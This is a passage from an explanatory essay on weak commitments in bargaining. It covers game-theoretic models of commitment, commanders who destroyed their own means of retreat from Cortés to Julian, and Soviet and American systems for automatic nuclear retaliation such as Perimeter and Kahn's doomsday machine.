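Many public commitments are weaker than any of these. In May 2015 the Greek prime minister, Alexis Tsipras, said there was no chance his government would back down on pensions and labour law. In July he accepted an €86 billion rescue package whose terms crossed almost all of his "red lines". In *Bargaining with Weak Precommitments*, Tatur asks why a leader would make such announcements when few people believe them.

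In Tatur's basic model, a buyer and a seller each propose a price and may try to commit to it, but each attempt has only a small chance of binding. The other side can see the attempt but not whether it has worked. If both sides are free and choose to compromise, they settle at a price between the two proposals. A tougher proposal therefore moves the compromise in the proposer's favour, even though it will probably not bind. As the probability of being bound approaches zero, the outcome approaches a Nash bargaining solution, weighted by the two sides' relative ability to commit and their skill at haggling. The initial proposals are slightly incompatible, and the parties almost always compromise. On this account, Tsipras's red lines could have won him a better final deal even though he later crossed them.

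Another way to model a weak commitment is to suppose that a few people really are stubborn and everyone else can imitate them. Dilip Abreu and Faruk Gul developed the leading model of this kind in 2000, and Wolitzky (2024) works through it in *Lecture 12*. Suppose Aruna demands 0.6 of the pie and Mohan demands 0.7. Each has a 1% chance of being a stubborn type who will never accept less, and is otherwise rational but able to pretend. Delay reduces the value of a deal to both at the same rate. Each then waits for the other to give in, which game theorists call a war of attrition.

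A rational player will keep waiting only if the other is likely enough to concede soon. By holding out, Mohan delays getting the 0.4 that Aruna is offering, in the hope of gaining another 0.3. Aruna hopes to gain the same amount but delays getting only 0.3. Mohan loses more by waiting, so Aruna must concede at a rate one third higher than his to keep him indifferent between waiting and conceding. Each day without a concession is therefore stronger evidence of stubbornness in her case than in his, and her reputation for it grows faster.

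Both reputations must reach certainty at the same moment, because a rational player who knew that the other was stubborn would give in at once. Mohan's reputation grows more slowly, so the two can reach certainty together only if he concedes at the outset with a probability of 68%. A rational Aruna then expects about 0.51 and a rational Mohan expects 0.4, although he demanded more than she did. If stubborn types were rarer, at one in 10,000, his probability of conceding immediately would rise to 90%. In this model, as in Dutta's, the more modest demand is the stronger commitment.

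If there are possible stubborn types for nearly every demand, each player can choose which to imitate. As the chance of real stubbornness shrinks towards zero, two equally patient players each get half the pie. If one is more patient, that player gets more. This is the same division as in Ariel Rubinstein's 1982 model, in which fully rational players take turns making offers. Even a small chance of stubbornness can give a player some protection under weaker assumptions. Wolitzky has shown that if an opponent thinks there is a one in 1,000 chance that a player is stubborn, that player can secure 13% of the pie, assuming only that the opponent responds rationally.

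The two approaches differ on how much a bargainer gains by being a little more credible than the other side. In Tatur's model, a seller who is three times as likely as the buyer to be bound gets a better price, however small both probabilities are. In models of stubborn types, this advantage disappears as the probabilities approach zero, because reputation grows exponentially and soon makes up for a lower starting point.

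Abreu and Gul's model also predicts that rational players will not haggle and that one of them will suddenly give in completely. Wolitzky calls these predictions counterfactual because studies of union contracts and online sales find more compromises than the theory allows. Olivier Compte and Philippe Jehiel showed that stubbornness may lose its effect when players have good alternatives outside the talks, because a rational player can leave instead of giving in.

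### How long commitments last and how many people must agree

In Ellingsen and Miettinen's model, negotiators commit once, before the talks. Miettinen and Perea (2015), in *Commitment in Alternating Offers Bargaining*, study commitments that lapse after each round, as when a delegation returns home for new instructions. The players take turns making offers, and committing to a larger share costs slightly more. They agree immediately, and the advantage shifts from the player who makes the first offer to the one who receives it. The proposer doesn't commit, because the offer already fixes what the proposer will keep and committing would only add a cost. The other player anticipates this and commits to the largest share that the proposer would rather give than wait for another round. If the talks can last for many rounds, committing costs almost nothing, and a pie received one round later is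 worth 90% as much, the proposer's share falls from about 0.53 in Rubinstein's model to about 0.47.

Ellingsen and Miettinen (2014), in *Tough negotiations*, found that if commitments last longer and decay at random, the outcome is a war of attrition with delay. A lasting commitment gives its owner a reason to wait for the other side's to fail, whereas a short-lived one can only shift the terms of the current round.

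When three or more players bargain, the effect of commitment depends on the voting rule. In *Commitment and Conflict in Multilateral Bargaining*, Miettinen and Vanberg (2023) model a group whose members can each try to commit to rejecting any offer below a chosen threshold. Each attempt has a fixed chance of success. If everyone must agree, there is always an equilibrium with wasteful delay, and equilibria without delay exist only when commitments are reliable enough and the group is small enough. If the rule requires even one vote fewer than unanimity, every equilibrium is efficient, because a member who commits to a large share can be left out of the deal, so members compete to be included instead of holding out. Miettinen and Vanberg connect this result to the European Union, where Commission presidents have called for more majority voting. Their model leaves out the main argument for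 unanimity, that it protects each member from decisions that would harm it.

### Commitments that the other side sees imperfectly

In all of these models, each side can see what the other has demanded, even if it cannot tell how firmly. As described earlier, Bagwell disagrees with van Damme and Hurkens about whether a first mover keeps its advantage when the second mover may misread the first move. A game in Huck and Müller's *Perfect versus imperfect observability* (1998) shows why they disagree. The leader chooses to be tough or mild, and the follower then yields or resists. The leader's payoff comes first.

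| | Follower yields | Follower resists |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader is tough** | 4.80, 2.40 | 1.60, 0.80 |
| **Leader is mild** | 6.40, 3.20 | 3.20, 4.80 |

The follower does best by yielding to a tough leader and resisting a mild one. If the follower can see the leader's choice, the leader should be tough, and gets 4.80. If the follower can't see it, then whatever the follower does, the leader does better by being mild. The follower knows this and resists, and the leader gets 3.20.

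Suppose the follower receives a report of the leader's choice that is wrong 1% of the time. A follower who is certain that the leader will be tough ignores any report of mildness, so the leader could be mild and get 6.40, because the follower would still yield. Toughness therefore can't be part of an equilibrium in which nobody randomises. The only such equilibrium is Bagwell's, in which the leader is mild and the follower resists, as they would if there were no report.

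In van Damme and Hurkens's equilibrium, the leader is tough 99% of the time and mild 1% of the time. A report of mildness is equally likely to be true or false, because mild choices are as rare as mistaken reports. The follower therefore has a reason to pay attention to such a report, and yields about half the time after receiving one. The follower resists just often enough to make the leader indifferent between being tough and being mild. The leader gets an average of 4.78, almost as much as with perfect observation, and would still get 4.60 if the report were wrong 10% of the time.

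In a third equilibrium, the leader is nearly always mild. Van Damme and Hurkens's theory for choosing between equilibria selects the one that favours the leader, and the players in Huck and Müller's laboratory test came close to the same outcome. Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger (1996), in *Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games*, show that with many leaders and followers, small errors in observation almost always leave at least one of the original outcomes nearly unchanged. Pelosse (2024), in *Sequential Contests When the Precision of Observation Is Endogenous*, finds that when the follower in a contest chooses how precise a signal to pay for, one equilibrium fully preserves the value of commitment.

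### Which assumptions drive the results

| Model | Main assumption | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Crawford | Players learn their revoking costs only after making demands, and the cost ignores the size of the concession | Breakdown is possible, and sometimes unavoidable |
| Muthoo | Players know the costs in advance, and the cost rises with the concession | Efficient agreement that favours the side with the higher marginal cost |
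| Ellingsen and Miettinen (2008) | Attempts are cheap and succeed with a fixed probability below 1, whatever the demand | Both demand everything, and breakdown has probability q² |
| Dutta | A greedier demand makes it harder for the other side to concede | Immediate agreement between familiar bargainers, approaching a Kalai solution |
| Abreu and Gul | Each side may be stubborn, and rational players can imitate stubbornness | The side that can better afford to wait gets more |
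| Bagwell | The follower sees the first move with slight error, and nobody randomises | The first mover's advantage disappears |

Breakdown depends more on whether asking for more makes a bargainer's commitment less likely to succeed than on private information. If it does, both sides have a reason to be moderate; otherwise, each may as well ask for everything. Crawford's players hide their costs and Muthoo's do not, but private costs are not necessary for breakdown. Ellingsen and Miettinen's negotiations break down even if each side can see whether the other is bound, and Dutta's 2011 paper finds breakdown with public costs when these are either zero or prohibitive.

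Which model fits best depends on the commitment device. A union leader who has promised members a certain wage usually loses more support by falling far short of it than slightly short, which fits Muthoo's and Dutta's assumptions. A delegate whose instructions cannot be changed before a deadline, or a machine that carries out a threat automatically, is bound to an extreme demand as tightly as to a modest one. Ellingsen and Miettinen's model fits these cases better, and it predicts that two sides with such devices will often destroy what they are bargaining over.

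## Destroyed lines of retreat in military history

A general who destroys his own line of retreat prevents his soldiers from running away. An enemy who learns of this can no longer expect them to flee. Only the effect on the enemy, which Schelling described in his passage on the burned bridge, is bargaining leverage. The effect on the soldiers can win a battle even if the enemy never learns that they can't retreat.

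Suppose two companies hold a position with a bridge behind them. If both stay, 80% of each company survives. If one runs while the other holds off the enemy, all the runners survive but only 10% of those who stay do. If both run, the enemy catches and kills half of them. Each company is safer running whatever the other does, so both run. Without the bridge, both stay and 80% survive instead of 50%. Each company gains because the other can no longer leave first, even if the enemy doesn't change its plans.

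### Cortés at Veracruz

In 1519, the Spanish conquistador Hernán Cortés had his ships disabled and then grounded or sunk on the coast of Mexico, though he is popularly remembered as having burned them.

Cortés had come from Cuba with orders from its governor, Diego Velázquez, to explore and trade. Navarrete (2019) explains in *Destruir las naves, una decisión estratégica* that Cortés and his captains rejected those orders, founded the town of Veracruz to escape the governor's authority, and sent envoys to Spain to plead their case before the king. This was rebellion, and Velázquez would have put them to death for it. Their only hope was to conquer enough land and take enough wealth to earn a royal pardon. But many of the men were still loyal to Velázquez, and others were afraid to march inland.

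In the *Second Letter of Hernando Cortés to Charles V*, Cortés (1520) described stranding his own ships to keep his men from leaving. Four men, two of them pilots, had confessed to a plan to seize a brigantine, kill its master and sail to Cuba to tell Velázquez about the ship carrying the envoys so that he could intercept it. Cortés punished them, but he feared that others would leave too once they saw how few the Spaniards were. On the pretext that the ships were unseaworthy, he had them stranded on the coast, "taking away all hope of leaving the country". He then marched inland with 15 horsemen and 300 foot soldiers. He left 150 men at Veracruz, and wrote that he no longer worried that they would desert after he left.

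Bernal Díaz del Castillo, a soldier on the expedition, wrote his *Historia verdadera de la Conquista de México* about fifty years later. He says that Cortés made the decision to destroy the ships openly, at the urging of his supporters, who pointed out that it would free about a hundred sailors to fight. Díaz suspected that Cortés had already decided and wanted the proposal to come from the men so that they would share the cost if anyone demanded payment for the ships. The Spaniards took the anchors, cables and sails ashore before sinking them.

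Other early writers disagree about the details. According to Mexica Podcast's *Burning the boats and sinking the ships*, Francisco López de Gómara, who got his information from Cortés, also described a group decision and counted five ships beached and four sunk. The conquistador Andrés de Tapia remembered six or seven ships, and another, Francisco de Aguilar, wrote that Cortés sent someone back to the ships in secret.

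Neither of the two main witnesses, Cortés and Díaz, mentions a fire. Both had reasons to slant their accounts. Mira Caballos (2019), in *Hernán Cortés y la construcción de su propio mito*, argues that Cortés used his letters to justify himself, leaving out other people's names and taking credit for every good decision. Díaz resented this and wanted the ordinary soldiers to share the honour. Navarrete thinks it most likely that Cortés acted with the consent of his leading captains.

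The Spaniards could still have left Mexico, though with much more trouble. Navarrete points out that they used some of the ships' timber in the fort at Veracruz but kept the metal fittings, which they could not have replaced locally. With these and fresh timber, they could have built new ships and sailed home. A year and a half later, they used the fittings on the brigantines they built to attack Tenochtitlan, the Mexica capital, which stood in a lake. Other ships could also still reach the coast. Eight or ten days after the stranding, Cortés heard that four ships sent by the governor of Jamaica had arrived. Stranding the ships was still enough to stop deserters, because a few men could steal a brigantine in a night but could not build one unnoticed.

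Everything in these accounts indicates that Cortés was sending a message to his own men. He did not claim to have been sending one to Moctezuma, the Mexica ruler, who may have learned about the ships anyway. *Reinterpretación del mito de Cortés desde el Materialismo Filosófico* (Vélez, 2016) describes the informers Moctezuma kept on the coast, and the obstacles and offers of tribute with which he tried to keep the Spaniards away from his capital. But there is no sign that the loss of the ships changed his policy.

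The expedition also succeeded for reasons unrelated to desperation. Cortés had spent three months on the coast making allies, including the ruler of Cempoala, whose province had 50,000 warriors according to Cortés. Navarrete concludes that the Spaniards were really betting on these alliances when they disabled their ships, because doing so put them at their allies' mercy.

### How the fire entered the story

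Historians disagree about when the story that Cortés burned his ships began. Navarrete calls the fire a romantic image invented centuries later. Vélez thinks writers borrowed it from the classics to make Cortés look greater. Atilano Gutiérrez (2026), in *¡A quemar las naves!*, traces it to Gómara's history of 1552. But the passages he quotes from Gómara concern the siege of Tenochtitlan, where the Spaniards planned to burn the city's canoes and did burn its houses, and none describes a fire at Veracruz.

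Atilano Gutiérrez mainly discusses a history that the retired judge Alonso de Zorita finished in 1585. This history is better evidence for a later date. Zorita had read both Cortés and Gómara. In his version, which also has no fire, Cortés persuades the ships' masters to bore holes in the hulls secretly and asks the pilots to spread word that shipworm has ruined the ships. The pilots are then to report this to him in front of the men, so that nobody can blame them afterwards. When some sailors ask to leave and others are too ashamed to ask, Cortés has the last ship broken up.

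Zorita compared Cortés to ancient commanders, including Alexander the Great, who burned his army's baggage before entering India; the Roman general Fabius Maximus, who burned his ships before a battle; and the emperor Julian, who burned his fleet in Persia. A reader who knew these stories could easily have imagined that Cortés burned his ships too.

### Agathocles, Xiang Yu and Han Xin

Agathocles, the ruler of Syracuse in Sicily, burned his ships after landing in Africa in 310 BC. A Carthaginian army was besieging his city, and he had slipped out with 60 ships to attack Carthage itself. The main account is by Diodorus of Sicily, who wrote more than two centuries later from earlier histories that are now lost. In his account, Agathocles told his men that he had vowed to burn the fleet as an offering to the goddesses Demeter and Persephone. Diodorus also says that Agathocles wanted to leave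 his soldiers no choice but to win, and that he had too few men to guard a fleet and fight a battle at the same time.

Diodorus also describes the enemy's reaction, which these stories rarely include. The Carthaginians who saw the fire were at first delighted, because they assumed that Agathocles had burned his ships out of fear of them. They saw it as bad news for Carthage only when his army marched inland, but they still fought. Agathocles won several victories but could not take the city, and in 307 BC he fled to Sicily. He had built new ships by then but left his army behind, so burning the original fleet had committed his soldiers more than it committed him. The soldiers killed his sons and made terms with Carthage.

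In 207 BC the Chinese rebel general Xiang Yu crossed a river to relieve the city of Julu, which a Qin dynasty army was besieging. He sank his boats, smashed the cooking pots, burned the huts and kept three days' rations. According to the historian Sima Qian, who wrote about a century later, he did this to show his soldiers that they would have to fight to the death. Xiang Yu then cut the Qin supply road and won after repeated attacks. Several other rebel armies had come to help the city but stayed in their camps and watched. Their commanders accepted his leadership afterwards because of his victory, rather than because he had destroyed his means of retreat.

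Han Xin, a Han general in the civil war that followed, used a trapped army to provoke an attack, whereas Schelling's trapped army deters one. At Jingxing, around 204 BC, he drew up 10,000 men with their backs to a river. The soldiers of the opposing state of Zhao laughed at what they took for a mistake. Han Xin advanced, then pretended to flee back to the river, which drew them out of their fortified camp. While his trapped men held on, 2,000 horsemen he had hidden nearby rode into the empty camp and put up Han flags. The Zhao army turned back, saw the flags and broke. When Han Xin's officers asked why he had ignored the military manuals, he replied that his men were raw troops and would have run if he had left them anywhere to run to. His position against the river kept his own soldiers in place and lured the Zhao army into the attack his plan required.

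### Tariq and Julian

Tariq ibn Ziyad led the Muslim army that crossed from North Africa to Spain in 711. In the familiar story, he burns his boats and tells his own soldiers that the sea is behind them and the enemy in front. The fire first appears in the work of the 12th-century geographer al-Idrisi, and the speech is best known from a 17th-century compilation. Ibn Abd al-Hakam, writing in the 9th century, describes borrowed boats ferrying the troops across in more than one trip and does not mention a fire, so the burning is probably a legend.

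The clearest failure is the Roman emperor Julian's burning of his own fleet in 363. He had invaded Persia with a supply fleet of about 1,100 vessels and won a battle outside the capital, Ctesiphon, on the Tigris. He judged the city too strong to besiege, turned inland and burned the fleet, keeping only a dozen small boats for building bridges. The historian Ammianus Marcellinus, who served on the campaign, explains that Julian wanted to keep the ships from the Persians and to free almost 20,000 men who had been hauling and steering them. Julian soon changed his mind and ordered the fires put out, but it was too late.

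Rather than retreat or fight a desperate Roman army, the Persians burned the crops and grass in its path and harassed it as it went hungry. Julian died of a wound in June. His successor, Jovian, had to negotiate while his army could neither feed itself nor leave, and according to Ammianus it starved for four days while the talks continued. Jovian gave up several frontier provinces and the fortress city of Nisibis in return for safe passage. Losing the fleet had weakened the Romans' bargaining position, because each day without an agreement hurt them more than it hurt the Persians.

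### When burning a bridge pays

*Bridge Burning and Escape Routes* (Pecorino, 2018) models how burning a bridge affects the enemy. Two sides fight over a prize, and each decides how much effort to spend. If the attacker spends X₁ and the defender spends X₂, and neither has a built-in advantage, the defender wins with probability X₂ʳ / (X₁ʳ + X₂ʳ), where r measures how strongly the odds respond to a difference in effort. Before the fight, either side can concede, in which case it loses as much as it would in defeat but saves the effort of fighting. The defender burns a bridge by increasing what she would lose in defeat, and the attacker sees her do it.

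Suppose r is 1.5, and each side gains 10 from victory and loses 10 in defeat. In equilibrium, each spends 7.5 on the fight and wins half the time, so each expects a net loss of 7.5. Both still fight, because conceding would mean losing 10. The table gives the results when the defender changes one of the two losses.

| Change | Defender's chance of winning a fight | Defender's payoff | Attacker's payoff |
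|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | −7.5 | −7.5 |
| Defender's loss in defeat rises to 20 | 65% | −10.8 | −9.8 |
| Defender's loss in defeat rises to 22 | No fight: attacker concedes | 10 | −10 |
| Attacker's loss in defeat falls to 5 | 61% | −5.0 | −4.5 |
| Attacker's loss in defeat falls to 2 | No fight: attacker concedes | 10 | −2 |

When the defender doubles her loss in defeat, she fights harder and wins more often, but she is worse off because the extra victories do not make up for the extra effort and heavier defeats. Pecorino proves that this is always so if the fight still takes place. Burning a bridge helps her only if it makes the attacker give up, which here requires her to raise her loss from 10 to about 22. If r is 1 or less, the attacker never gives up, so she should leave the bridge standing.

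The condition is strict, and Pecorino adds a reason why it may fail even when the numbers seem to satisfy it. In a long war, an army destroyed at the river can't fight in the next campaign, so the attacker has more to gain from winning and is less likely to concede.

The model treats each army as a single player who chooses how hard to fight, so it leaves out the effect on a commander's own soldiers. It cannot explain the case of Han Xin, who wanted the enemy to attack but needed to keep his own troops from running. A general in his position may gain from cutting off his army's retreat even when r is low and the enemy is certain to fight.

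### Leaving the enemy a way out

*The Art of War*, the ancient Chinese manual attributed to Sun Tzu, advises a general to put his own troops where they cannot escape and to leave an opening when he surrounds an enemy. Both rules rest on the belief that trapped soldiers fight harder. Schelling noted that Xenophon followed them too.

In Pecorino's model, the second piece of advice is much safer. Cutting the attacker's loss in defeat from 10 to 5 makes him fight less hard, and both sides are better off even though they still fight. This holds for every value of r that Pecorino considers, including those for which burning a bridge can never work, because the defender weakens her opponent's resolve without adding to her own losses. If she cuts his loss far enough and r is above 1, he leaves without a fight.

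Pecorino applies the idea to dictators who might step down if they could count on a safe exile. He cites a 2018 newspaper article arguing that rulers such as Nicolás Maduro of Venezuela and Daniel Ortega of Nicaragua might cling to power because they could not count on one.

Leaving an escape route open also creates a commitment problem. An enemy who escapes may come back, so the side that let him go has a reason to attack him as he retreats. In one reading of Sun Tzu that Pecorino mentions, the general leaves the exit open to set up an ambush. This can work once, but an enemy who expects an ambush will fight as if there were no exit. To get the benefit in the table, the general has to convince the enemy that the retreat will be safe.

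### What famous victories can show

In the title of his chapter on Cortés's destruction of his ships, Zorita promised many examples of other captains who had done the same. Such a list is a poor guide to whether the tactic works. Suppose 20 armies destroy their line of retreat and 5 of them win, while 20 similar armies keep theirs and 10 win. A writer who collects only victories won without a line of retreat will have five examples of success from a tactic that halved the chance of winning. A fair test would also need the defeats and comparable armies that kept their line of retreat. Even then, the comparison could mislead, because generals who take such a step are often already in unusual trouble, as Cortés and Agathocles were.

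Writers also change the motive when they retell a case. Ammianus says Julian burned his fleet for practical reasons, but in Zorita's version Julian throws supplies overboard to make his men fight and burns the ships to stop them from boarding. Zorita still called Cortés's act brave but rash, and thought commanders should cut off their men's escape only when the enemy was not strong enough to put the outcome in doubt.

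The better-documented cases show that commanders have removed an exit to hold their own troops together, and that armies have won afterwards. They offer almost no evidence that doing so gives leverage over an enemy. No source for any of the six cases describes an opponent who backed down because the other army could not retreat. The Carthaginians misread the signal, the Zhao army attacked because of it, and the Persians relied on hunger to defeat their opponents. But chroniclers of battles would tend to miss cases where deterrence worked, because an enemy who sees the burned bridge and goes home leaves no battle to describe.

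## Automatic nuclear retaliation

A country that threatens to answer a nuclear attack in kind has the same problem as the defender in the two-step threat game. Once the attack has happened, retaliation can't undo it. In 1960, Herman Kahn, a nuclear strategist at the RAND Corporation, wrote that a president whose anger had cooled might see less sense in revenge than in "trying to make the best of a bad situation" (quoted in Wohlstetter, 2010, *Herman Kahn*).

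An enemy who foresees this may doubt that the president would be willing to retaliate. The enemy may also hope to prevent retaliation by killing the president or cutting communications first. A commitment in Schelling's sense addresses the willingness to retaliate, but governments designed most of their systems to preserve the ability to do so.

Doubts about a country's willingness to retaliate matter less when the threatened loss is huge. If an attacker would gain 1 from an unanswered attack and lose 100 from an answered one, a 1% chance of retaliation is enough to make the expected result of attacking a loss. Kahn observed that an enemy can never rule out a reply sent by accident or in desperation. Making retaliation certain would add more to a threat meant to deter a smaller act, such as seizing an ally's territory, because an attacker may think the chance of a nuclear reply to that is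 close to zero.

### Delegated authority and launch on warning

The mildest remedy is to let someone else decide whether to retaliate. In late 1959, President Eisenhower approved instructions that gave senior commanders advance authority to use nuclear weapons in an emergency, according to the National Security Archive's *First Documented Evidence That U.S. Presidents Predelegated Nuclear Weapons Release Authority* (1998). They could act if, for example, Soviet missiles were heading for the United States and nobody could reach the president. Presidents allowed almost automatic use against incoming bombers, but the Archive's later documents show that they tried to prevent impulsive use elsewhere.

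Like the insurance company in Schelling's example, a general may be more willing than the principal to carry out a threat. Slantchev points out that the military has a clear mission to defend the country and may not face the pressures that a civilian government does. But Washington kept the instructions secret, so they could influence Soviet leaders only if those leaders guessed or discovered that they existed.

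Launch on warning means firing after sensors detect an attack but before the enemy's missiles land. It leaves the decision with the leaders but gives them only minutes to make it. Varfolomei Korobushin, a former deputy chief of staff of the Soviet missile forces, gave the Soviet timings in a 1992 interview printed in Hines, Mishulovich and Shull's *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985* (1995). Satellites could detect a launch about 30 minutes before impact, but commanders did not treat an attack as confirmed until radar had traced the missiles' path, with about 14 minutes left. The launch order took 13 seconds to reach the silos and the missiles needed 60 seconds to prepare, so the leaders had less than 13 minutes to decide.

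A leader in this position chooses between using the missiles and losing them, which may be easier than ordering revenge from a ruined capital. The drawback is that the decision depends on the warning system. Andrian Danilevich, a Soviet General Staff officer, said in an interview published by the National Security Archive that flocks of geese had set off false warnings, and that the Soviets responded by involving several people in the decision. *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* (Burr and Savranskaya, 2009) reports that in the 1960s the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, forbade officials even to discuss launch on warning.

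### Perimeter, the Soviet "Dead Hand"

Soviet engineers devised Perimeter, better known as the Dead Hand, in the 1970s so that surviving missiles could still receive a launch order after an attack had killed the leadership. One of its developers, Colonel Valery Yarynich, later described it to Western writers. West Hawaii Today (2012) calls the system he worked on "partially automatic".

In Yarynich's account, which ABC News' *Russia's 'Doomsday Machine' Still Ready for Action?* summarises, officials had to switch Perimeter on during a crisis. It then monitored seismic, radiation and air-pressure sensors for signs of a nuclear explosion. If it found any, it tried to contact political and military leaders. If nobody answered, authority to launch passed to duty officers in a protected bunker. They could fire command rockets, which would fly over the country and radio launch orders to the missiles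 below.

*Russia's Doomsday Weapons* (Blair, 1993) describes a test of the system on 13 November 1984. The Soviet General Staff sent a message containing part of the unlock codes to a radio station near Moscow. The station transmitted the order to launch a command rocket from the Kapustin Yar test site. The rocket relayed the launch order to a missile in Kazakhstan, which flew to a target area on the Kamchatka peninsula. American intelligence tracked both launches, which were 40 minutes apart.

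Witnesses disagree about how much the people in the bunker had to decide. Blair wrote that a small team carried out "certain mechanical procedures" and machines did the rest. Korobushin said light, radiation and pressure would trigger the system without anyone pushing a button, but only after someone had switched it on in a crisis. Viktor Surikov, a missile engineer, told Hines and colleagues in 1993 that he had designed this sensor trigger and his superiors had approved it. But Marshal Sergei Akhromeev rejected it on Korobushin's advice, and nobody built it. Danilevich also said the Soviets built command rockets but rejected full automation because it could start a war by accident.

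Surikov's version deserves the most weight. An engineer has little reason to invent the rejection of his own design, and two other insiders, Danilevich and Yarynich, also describe a system that was not fully automatic. Korobushin had been asked about an American plan to strike Soviet command centres early in a war, and he had a motive to make that plan sound futile. The matter isn't settled, however, because Burr and Savranskaya report that several interviewees said the Soviet military had deployed the automatic trigger.

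Even if a person made the final decision, it is unclear how freely they would have made it. The journalist Thompson (2009) describes an officer alone underground with a checklist he has been trained to follow, surrounded by evidence that his country has been destroyed. When Thompson asked Yarynich what he would do, Yarynich replied, "I cannot say if I would push the button."

### Kahn's doomsday machine

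Kahn imagined a device that would retaliate without a human decision. In a 1960 text reprinted as *Herman Kahn's Doomsday Machine* (2014), he supposes that $10 billion would buy a machine able to destroy all human life. Its builders bury it thousands of feet underground and connect it to a computer with hundreds of sensors across the United States. If five nuclear bombs explode on American soil, the machine goes off. A Soviet leader who ordered such an attack would kill his own population, whether or not the American president wanted to retaliate.

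Apart from the risk of programming errors, Kahn thought a doomsday machine would seem the ideal deterrent to a direct attack. He then extended the idea to smaller provocations: the United States could publish a criminal code for the Soviet Union and program the computer to blow up the world if it detected a violation. But the Soviet Union would hurry to build its own machine and publish its own code, just as both drivers in a game of chicken race to throw away their steering wheels. The first paragraph of each code would probably forbid the other side from having a doomsday machine.

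Kahn's main objection to the Doomsday Machine was that nobody could control it. He wanted a deterrent to be frightening, inexorable, persuasive and cheap, but also controllable and not prone to accidents. The machine makes an attack less likely, but if deterrence fails, the machine kills too many people and gives nobody a chance to intervene. Putting a human in charge wouldn't be enough, because no country would want to pay billions to give a few individuals that power over the world. He also thought building such a machine might provoke an enemy more than an attack would.

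He expected most decision-makers to accept a large risk of surprise attack, or make concessions close to surrender, rather than buy one. He found a similar preference when he asked people to make a milder choice, between an invulnerable system with a 1% risk of accidental war and one that was safe from accidents but open to a clever attack. Most chose the second.

A fully automatic Perimeter would have been closer to what Kahn called a Homicide Pact Machine, which destroys the enemy instead of the whole world. He thought it had many of the same drawbacks as a Doomsday Machine in a less extreme form, and worried that some people no longer found the idea bizarre.

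### Why keep it secret?

A doomsday machine deters only an enemy who knows about it. The plot of Stanley Kubrick's 1964 film *Dr. Strangelove* depends on a Soviet doomsday machine that has not yet been announced. The real Soviet government did not announce Perimeter either, so its adversaries could not see the commitment. When Blair described the system in 1993, The Independent reported that other specialists thought his claim unlikely but not impossible.

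Meanwhile, Soviet officials advertised a commitment they did not have. Officials at every level said they would answer a single American nuclear weapon with their full arsenal. Danilevich called these statements propaganda and said the leaders would have met to discuss what to do.

Thompson asked why the Soviet Union had hidden Perimeter, which could have strengthened its threats. The Soviets were habitually secretive, and officials feared that the Americans would find a way to disable it. But The Dish's *The Soviet Doomsday Machine* (2009) quotes him giving another reason, that the Soviets had also built the system to deter themselves. Yarynich and another insider, Zheleznyakov, told him that guaranteed retaliation would keep an overeager leader from launching too soon. In a passage reproduced in WarfareSims' *Perimeter, again*, Zheleznyakov says the purpose was "to cool down all these hotheads".

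Suppose a leader receives a warning of attack and judges that launching on a false alarm would mean a loss of 100. If the alarm is real, waiting would mean an extra loss of 50, because the enemy might destroy the country's ability to reply. Launching at once is then better only if the leader thinks the warning is more than 67% likely to be true. If Perimeter reduces the loss from waiting from 50 to 5, that threshold rises to 95%, even if the Americans don't know the system exists.

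This explains the secrecy better than deterrence does, but it rests on the recollections of men who worked on the system and might want to present it as a safety measure. It also requires the leader to trust Perimeter. Viktor Yesin, a former chief of staff of the missile forces, says in Warrior Maven's *This Might Be Russia's Scariest Doomsday Weapon* that the system still functions and has even improved, but could launch only the few missiles that survived a first attack.

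Danilevich described another way to make waiting safe, which is to put enough missiles on submarines and mobile launchers that no attack could destroy them all. Soviet planners thought a tenth of their original arsenal could do unacceptable damage. Such forces give leaders the same reason to wait as Perimeter does, and leave the decision to people who have had time to find out what happened.

### Threats that leave something to chance

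A government that cannot credibly threaten to start a nuclear war may still be able to threaten to do something that might start one. Schelling called this a "threat that leaves something to chance". It is credible because each side only has to stay a little longer in a situation that could escalate out of control, and nobody has to choose nuclear war.

Slantchev illustrates it with a modified game of chess. If one player's queen and the other's knight have both crossed the middle of the board, a referee rolls a die. On a six, both players suffer a disaster worse than losing. The referee rolls again after each move until one player withdraws. In a harsher version, the risk grows with every roll.

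| Roll | Risk on this roll | Chance that disaster has struck by now |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17% | 17% |
| 2 | 33% | 44% |
| 3 | 50% | 72% |
| 4 | 67% | 91% |
| 5 | 83% | 98% |
| 6 | 100% | 100% |

Suppose that winning has a payoff of 2 and disaster −10, while withdrawing has a payoff of −1 for Ann and −5 for Boris. If Ann were sure that Boris would withdraw right after the next roll, her expected payoff from staying for it would be 2(1 − r) − 10r, or 2 − 12r, where r is the risk of disaster on that roll. This is better than −1 only if r is below 25%, so she would accept the first roll at most. By the same calculation, Boris would accept any risk below 58%, which covers the first three rolls. If both know this, Ann withdraws before the die is rolled. If she wrongly thinks Boris is the weaker player, they both run a 17% risk before she gives up. Two players like Boris might stay for three rolls,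 which carry a combined 72% risk of disaster.

The risk has to be high enough to make the opponent back down but low enough for the threatener to accept, and the gap between those levels can be small. In Slantchev's main example, a defender faces a challenger who may be weak, or tough enough to attack despite any threat. A weak challenger backs down only if the chance of war is above 80%. A defender who must threaten certain war will do so only if the challenger is less than 80% likely to be tough. If the defender can threaten a smaller chance of war instead, that limit rises only to 83%.

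The opponent must also be able to see the risk. Blair thought the danger of Perimeter launching by accident clearly rose in a crisis, when officials would switch it on. If they did so in secret, both countries would run the extra risk, but the United States would have no new reason to back down.

### False alarms

A machine that acted on warnings alone could launch in response to a false alarm. On 9 November 1979, computers at the North American air defence headquarters displayed a massive Soviet missile attack because data from a training exercise had entered the live system. Officers checked with the radar and satellite stations, which had detected no missiles. In June 1980 a faulty chip caused American displays to show changing numbers of incoming missiles, and bomber crews started their engines before duty officers concluded that there was no attack.

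On 26 September 1983, Soviet satellites registered sunlight on clouds as the launch of five American missiles. The duty officer, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, reported a malfunction, partly because he expected a real attack to involve far more missiles. His superiors might have been easier to alarm. Since 1981, the KGB's main task had been to spot preparations for a surprise nuclear strike, according to the History News Network's *The Soviet Side of the 1983 War Scare*.

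The Federation of American Scientists' *Strategic Command and Control* describes a later case in which a rocket launch activated President Boris Yeltsin's nuclear briefcase. He and his advisers held an emergency teleconference that ended after about eight minutes, perhaps two minutes before the deadline for a decision.

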